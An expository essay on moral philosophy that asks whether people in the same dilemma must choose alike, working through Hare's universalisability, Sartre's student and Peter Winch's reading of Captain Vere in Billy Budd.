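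Mill complained that other systems had no umpire between conflicting moral laws. Sidgwick had no umpire between utility and self-interest, since he took each to be a first principle. A utilitarian can correctly answer that self-interest isn't a *moral* principle, so the borrower still has only one duty, to refuse. Sidgwick's dualism is therefore not a conflict of duties, but the borrower can know his duty without knowing whether he has most reason to do it.

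Parfit similarly distinguishes between an impartial point of view, from which everyone matters equally, and a personal one, from which people have stronger reasons to care about themselves and those they love. He thinks we can't easily combine the two and shouldn't expect a precise answer when they conflict. People therefore often have sufficient reason to do what either point of view supports. On this account, the borrower could rationally hand over the sword or refuse, even if only refusing is right.

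Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires. He concludes that either rule consequentialism is false or people don't always have sufficient reason to do what morality requires. If the second is true, the borrower might have a clear duty to refuse but still lack sufficient reason to let his friend kill him.

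## Must everyone facing the same dilemma choose alike?

Suppose two borrowers each have a mad friend holding a knife to their throat. One refuses to hand over the sword and the other gives it up. If refusing is the only right act, the borrower who gave in did wrong, however readily we forgive him. The case is more puzzling when two people in the same situation make opposite choices, both believe they did what they ought to do, and neither seems mistaken. If a moral judgement about one person holds for everyone in the same situation, each has in effect laid down a law for the other, and the two laws contradict each other.

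### Judgements and maxims

Philosophers call a moral judgement universalisable if anyone who makes it about one person must also make it about everyone in a relevantly similar situation. If the borrower ought to keep the sword, any other borrower whose case is the same in the ways that matter ought to keep theirs too. This differs from Kant's universal law test, which is whether a maxim could be a law that everyone acts on.

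Suppose a villager is wondering whether to be a complete pacifist when raiders attack. To apply Kant's test, he imagines a world in which everybody is a pacifist. Pacifism works well there because there are no raiders. The universalisability of judgements requires only that, if he thinks he ought not to fight, he thinks the same about any villager facing equally violent raiders. He can meet this requirement without imagining a world of pacifists.

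Kant's test and universalisability also have different consequences for conflicts. A maxim that passes Kant's test is only permissible, so two people can act on opposite maxims without contradiction. But "I ought to stay" is a claim about duty, and universalisability extends that claim to everyone in the same position, but doesn't show that it is true. A man who thinks he ought to persecute his neighbours for their religion meets the requirement as long as he accepts that others ought to persecute him if he shared that religion.

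### Sartre's student

In his lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), Sartre describes a student torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His parents had quarrelled, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. Anything the student did for his mother was sure to help her, but if he set out for England, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or arrive only to fill in forms in an office.

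Sartre argues that nothing could settle for his student whether to stay with his mother or go to fight. Christians are taught to love their neighbour and choose the harder path, but not which path is harder. Sartre thinks Kant's Formula of Humanity doesn't help either, because if the student stays, he risks treating the soldiers who fight for him as means, and if he goes, he risks treating his mother as one. The claim about his mother is doubtful, because a son who goes to fight isn't using his mother for anything. But it doesn't follow that he should go, since he could fail her without using her.

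The student hoped to follow his stronger feeling. Sartre replies that the student could prove he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so he couldn't consult the feeling beforehand. Asking for advice wouldn't help either, because anyone who picks a priest from the resistance rather than a collaborator already knows roughly what the priest will say. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, since "no rule of general morality can show you what you ought to do".

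Yet Sartre also claims in the lecture that whoever chooses for himself chooses for all mankind. He says that a man who marries commits everyone to monogamy, and that people should always ask what would happen if everyone did as they do. A student who stays with his mother would therefore be legislating for every son in his position, and another who left for England would legislate the opposite.

Sartre can consistently hold that no rule exists before the choice and that the choice creates one. But it is hard to see why every choice should create a rule for other people. A man who marries needn't think that bachelors are making a mistake, and the student can decide to stay without thinking that he *ought* to. Sartre also compares moral choice to painting, where nobody can say in advance which picture the artist ought to paint. But two artists who paint different pictures don't contradict each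 other, as two legislators would if they made opposite laws for the same people. If the comparison is right, two students who choose differently aren't legislating for each other.

### What "I ought" commits someone to

R. M. Hare made universalisability part of the meaning of moral words. His theory, universal prescriptivism, holds that a moral judgement applies to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances and also guides action. A student who sincerely accepts that he ought to stay will stay if he can. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, summarises the universal part of the theory. Someone makes a moral judgement only if they accept a universal principle that, together with the non-moral facts, entails it. The student's reasoning might be:

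1. Anyone whose mother would despair without him, and who could probably do little in the war, ought to stay with her.
2. My mother would despair without me, and I could probably do little in the war.
3. So I ought to stay with her.

Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones, and a universal principle can be as detailed as the student likes, provided that it doesn't name him or anyone else. So Hare can accept that no ready-made rule covered the student's case. He can also allow a student with a sister at home to reach a different verdict, because the sister could look after their mother.

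Suppose two students are alike in every relevant way, but one thinks he ought to stay and the other thinks he ought to go. On Hare's view they disagree, like two doctors who recommend opposite treatments for the same patient. The student who stays must think that the other should have stayed too. Each can sincerely hold his own law, but nobody can consistently accept both, assuming that nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. We can't tell from universalisability which student is mistaken, and Hare left that question to what he called critical thinking.

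People often see such choices differently. The student who stays may be sure of his own duty without wanting to say that the other did wrong.

### Captain Vere and Billy Budd

In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), the British philosopher Peter Winch argued that this reluctance could be justified. His main example is Herman Melville's short novel *Billy Budd*. *Innocent Before God* (2006) describes the novel's setting as a British warship in 1797, during a war with France and a time of naval mutinies. Billy is a young sailor whose only flaw is a stammer. The master-at-arms, John Claggart, falsely accuses him of plotting mutiny. Billy can't get any words out to defend himself, so he strikes Claggart and kills him.

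In Melville's *Billy Budd* (1924), Captain Vere is the only witness at Billy's trial for the blow that killed Claggart. Vere believes Billy is innocent before God, but military law makes the blow a capital crime, and he fears leniency would encourage another mutiny. He persuades the reluctant officers to convict, and Billy hangs.

Winch imagined himself in Vere's position, with the same facts and arguments before him, and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy, but he didn't conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes the central passage, in which Winch considers two people whose situations aren't relevantly different. One says that an act is the right thing for him to do, and the other says that it is the wrong thing for him. Winch maintains that "it can be that both are correct".

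Henry Sidgwick held that if I judge an act right for myself, I implicitly judge it right for anyone whose nature and circumstances don't differ from mine in important ways. Winch disagreed, but only about a certain class of first-person moral judgements, as an essay in The Montreal Review notes. He also denied that believing an act to be right makes it right.

Winch's argument turns on four statements that cannot all be true:

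- **Vere's judgement:** Vere ought to condemn Billy.
- **Winch's judgement:** In Vere's place, Winch ought not to condemn Billy.
- **Sameness:** Vere's situation and the one Winch imagines are relevantly alike.
- **Universalisability:** If one person ought to do something, so ought anyone in a relevantly similar situation.

The two judgements don't contradict each other on their own, because they are about different people. But if Vere ought to condemn Billy, sameness and universalisability imply that Winch ought to do so in his place. Winch would then have a duty both to condemn Billy and not to condemn him. He avoids this conflict by giving up universalisability for judgements of this kind.

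### Is the argument sound?

The argument works only if both judgements are correct, and Winch's unwillingness to criticise Vere doesn't show that they are. People often decline to blame someone who made a painful decision honestly, even when they think he decided wrongly. A reader can admire Vere's seriousness and still think he should have spared Billy. Winch goes further and thinks Vere did what was right for him, but he needs a reason for this view that is stronger than the case for universalisability.

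The case for requiring everyone to choose alike is very strong. Leo Zaibert, in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021), observes that the principle of treating like cases alike seems almost axiomatic. If two captains faced identical trials and only one was right to hang his sailor, we would expect some difference between them to explain why.

Winch's view may also reintroduce a universal principle. Because he denies that thinking an act right makes it so, he has to explain why Vere was right when a captain who hanged Billy out of spite would have been wrong. The natural explanation is that Vere took both the law and Billy's innocence seriously and found that he had to enforce the law. But that suggests that anyone who weighs such demands honestly, and finds that he must act in a certain way, is right to do so. Winch could reply that this principle cannot guide Vere, because it applies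 only once he has found what he must do. That is true, but universalisability does not require a principle to guide decisions.

*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends Winch, arguing that nobody has refuted him. According to the paper, many moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, will probably insist that either Vere or Winch was mistaken. This position is consistent, and it implies that only one of the two laws holds.

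In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Lilian Alweiss defends a Kantian view against Winch. She argues that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to answer a moral problem, so Winch's examples don't show that moral issues are independent of theory. She also claims that Vere's duty to Billy is moral and his duty to the navy is political, a claim Reid responds to in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019). On Alweiss's account, "Vere ought to condemn Billy" and "Winch ought not to" could use "ought" in different senses, like "the law requires it" and "morality forbids it". Vere tells the court that private conscience should give way to the military code. But he still has to decide whether to obey the code, and two captains could disagree about that while using "ought" in the same sense.

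### Different people, different duties

Another response is to deny that Vere and Winch are relevantly alike. Vere has given his life to the navy and accepted its discipline, while Winch has not. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that what someone should do depends partly on the kind of person they are, but rejects his conclusions. If such differences are relevant, they can explain opposite verdicts without any exception to universalisability. Sidgwick's principle already allows for this, because it mentions a person's nature as well as their circumstances.

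Both verdicts can then be universal. Everyone like Vere ought to condemn Billy, and everyone like Winch ought to refuse. These laws don't contradict each other, because there is nobody they both apply to.

This works well for commitments a person has made. A captain who has sworn to enforce naval law has a duty that a passenger on his ship lacks. It works less well for character. If a man's harshness could make it right for him to hang Billy, a harsh character would justify harsh acts. And if every detail of a person's character counts, each law will apply to just one person, like the maxim of the killer who specified his victim's height to several decimal places. Zaibert likewise concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives the recent challenges, but not in a way that should inspire anyone.

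Thomas also denies that a person's character affects what they ought to do, and proposes a different explanation. He borrows an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that Desdemona's murder is worse from Othello's position than from a bystander's, because Othello is responsible for it. Thomas thinks the values in a situation are the same for everybody, but people's reasons vary depending on whether they would carry out the act or only observe it. Vere would be the one to condemn Billy, whereas Winch is only observing.

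The difference between doing and observing explains why someone may refuse to do an evil act even if the evil will happen anyway, but it doesn't explain Winch's case. Winch said that he could not have passed the sentence in Vere's place, where he would have been acting, not observing. Thomas wants his account to cover people who could both act, but two captains with identical trials would have the same role and, on his account, the same reasons.

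### When either choice is allowed

Two people can also choose differently because morality allows both choices. David Wiggins suggested that Vere and Winch could recognise all the same values but weigh them differently. In his view, values are of many kinds and can't always be compared, so they need not determine a single verdict. Thomas, following Samuel Guttenplan, objects that people may weigh values differently even if there is one best way to weigh them. This is right, but it shows only that there could be a single answer.

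If there isn't, everyone in Vere's position may condemn Billy and everyone may refuse. These universal permissions don't contradict each other. Each of the two students would likewise have only a disjunctive duty, to stay or go. This seems the best account of the students, because it explains why the one who stays needn't criticise the one who leaves, and it is consistent with Sartre's view that no rule selects one of the options.

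The account fits Vere less well. He thought he *had* to condemn Billy, and Winch thought he himself would have *had* to refuse, so both would be wrong about their own duty. Billy could also complain that if the court was free to spare him, it didn't need to hang him. This complaint isn't decisive, because many people think a bystander may either divert the trolley or leave it alone, though diverting it kills someone. But a defendant can expect more from a court than from a bystander, and a judge who says "I may hang you or let you go, and I have decided to hang you" has not given a reason for the sentence.

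### "I could not have done it"

Winch's statement "I could not have condemned Billy" sounds like a claim about himself, not about what captains ought to do. He thought that making a decision like Vere's is partly finding out about oneself. Vere discovers that he can't disregard the law, and Winch discovers that he can't send an innocent man to his death.

If that is all they discover, their judgements don't conflict. One surgeon may be able to operate on her own child and another may be unable to, but both can accept the same view about whether surgeons should. But Winch would then have no counterexample to universalisability, because he wouldn't have judged that condemning Billy was wrong for him. Thomas similarly separates what Vere was psychologically able to do from what he had reason to do.

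Winch would answer that he meant a *moral* impossibility, not a failure of nerve. People are often physically able to betray a friend yet find it unthinkable, but this settles what they ought to do only if they are right to find it unthinkable. Many people have found it unthinkable to free a slave or marry someone of another faith. A miser who can't bring himself to repay a debt still owes the money, so "ought implies can" doesn't excuse everything a person finds impossible. If Billy's innocence justifies Winch's refusal, the same fact held for Vere.

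### If both laws held

None of these responses leaves two contradictory laws in force. If Winch is right, both judgements are correct, but neither is a law for anyone else. For both laws to hold, everyone in Vere's position would need to have a duty to condemn Billy and a duty not to. Both laws would apply to Vere and to Winch, so each man would do wrong whatever he decided.

Someone who believes in genuine dilemmas could accept this without contradiction by giving up the principles about "ought" that rule dilemmas out. Winch did not believe it, since he thought Vere had acted rightly. But it would give the two students a different reason to be slow to criticise each other. The one who stayed and the one who left would each have kept one law and broken the other, so neither could reproach the other student without admitting a similar fault.
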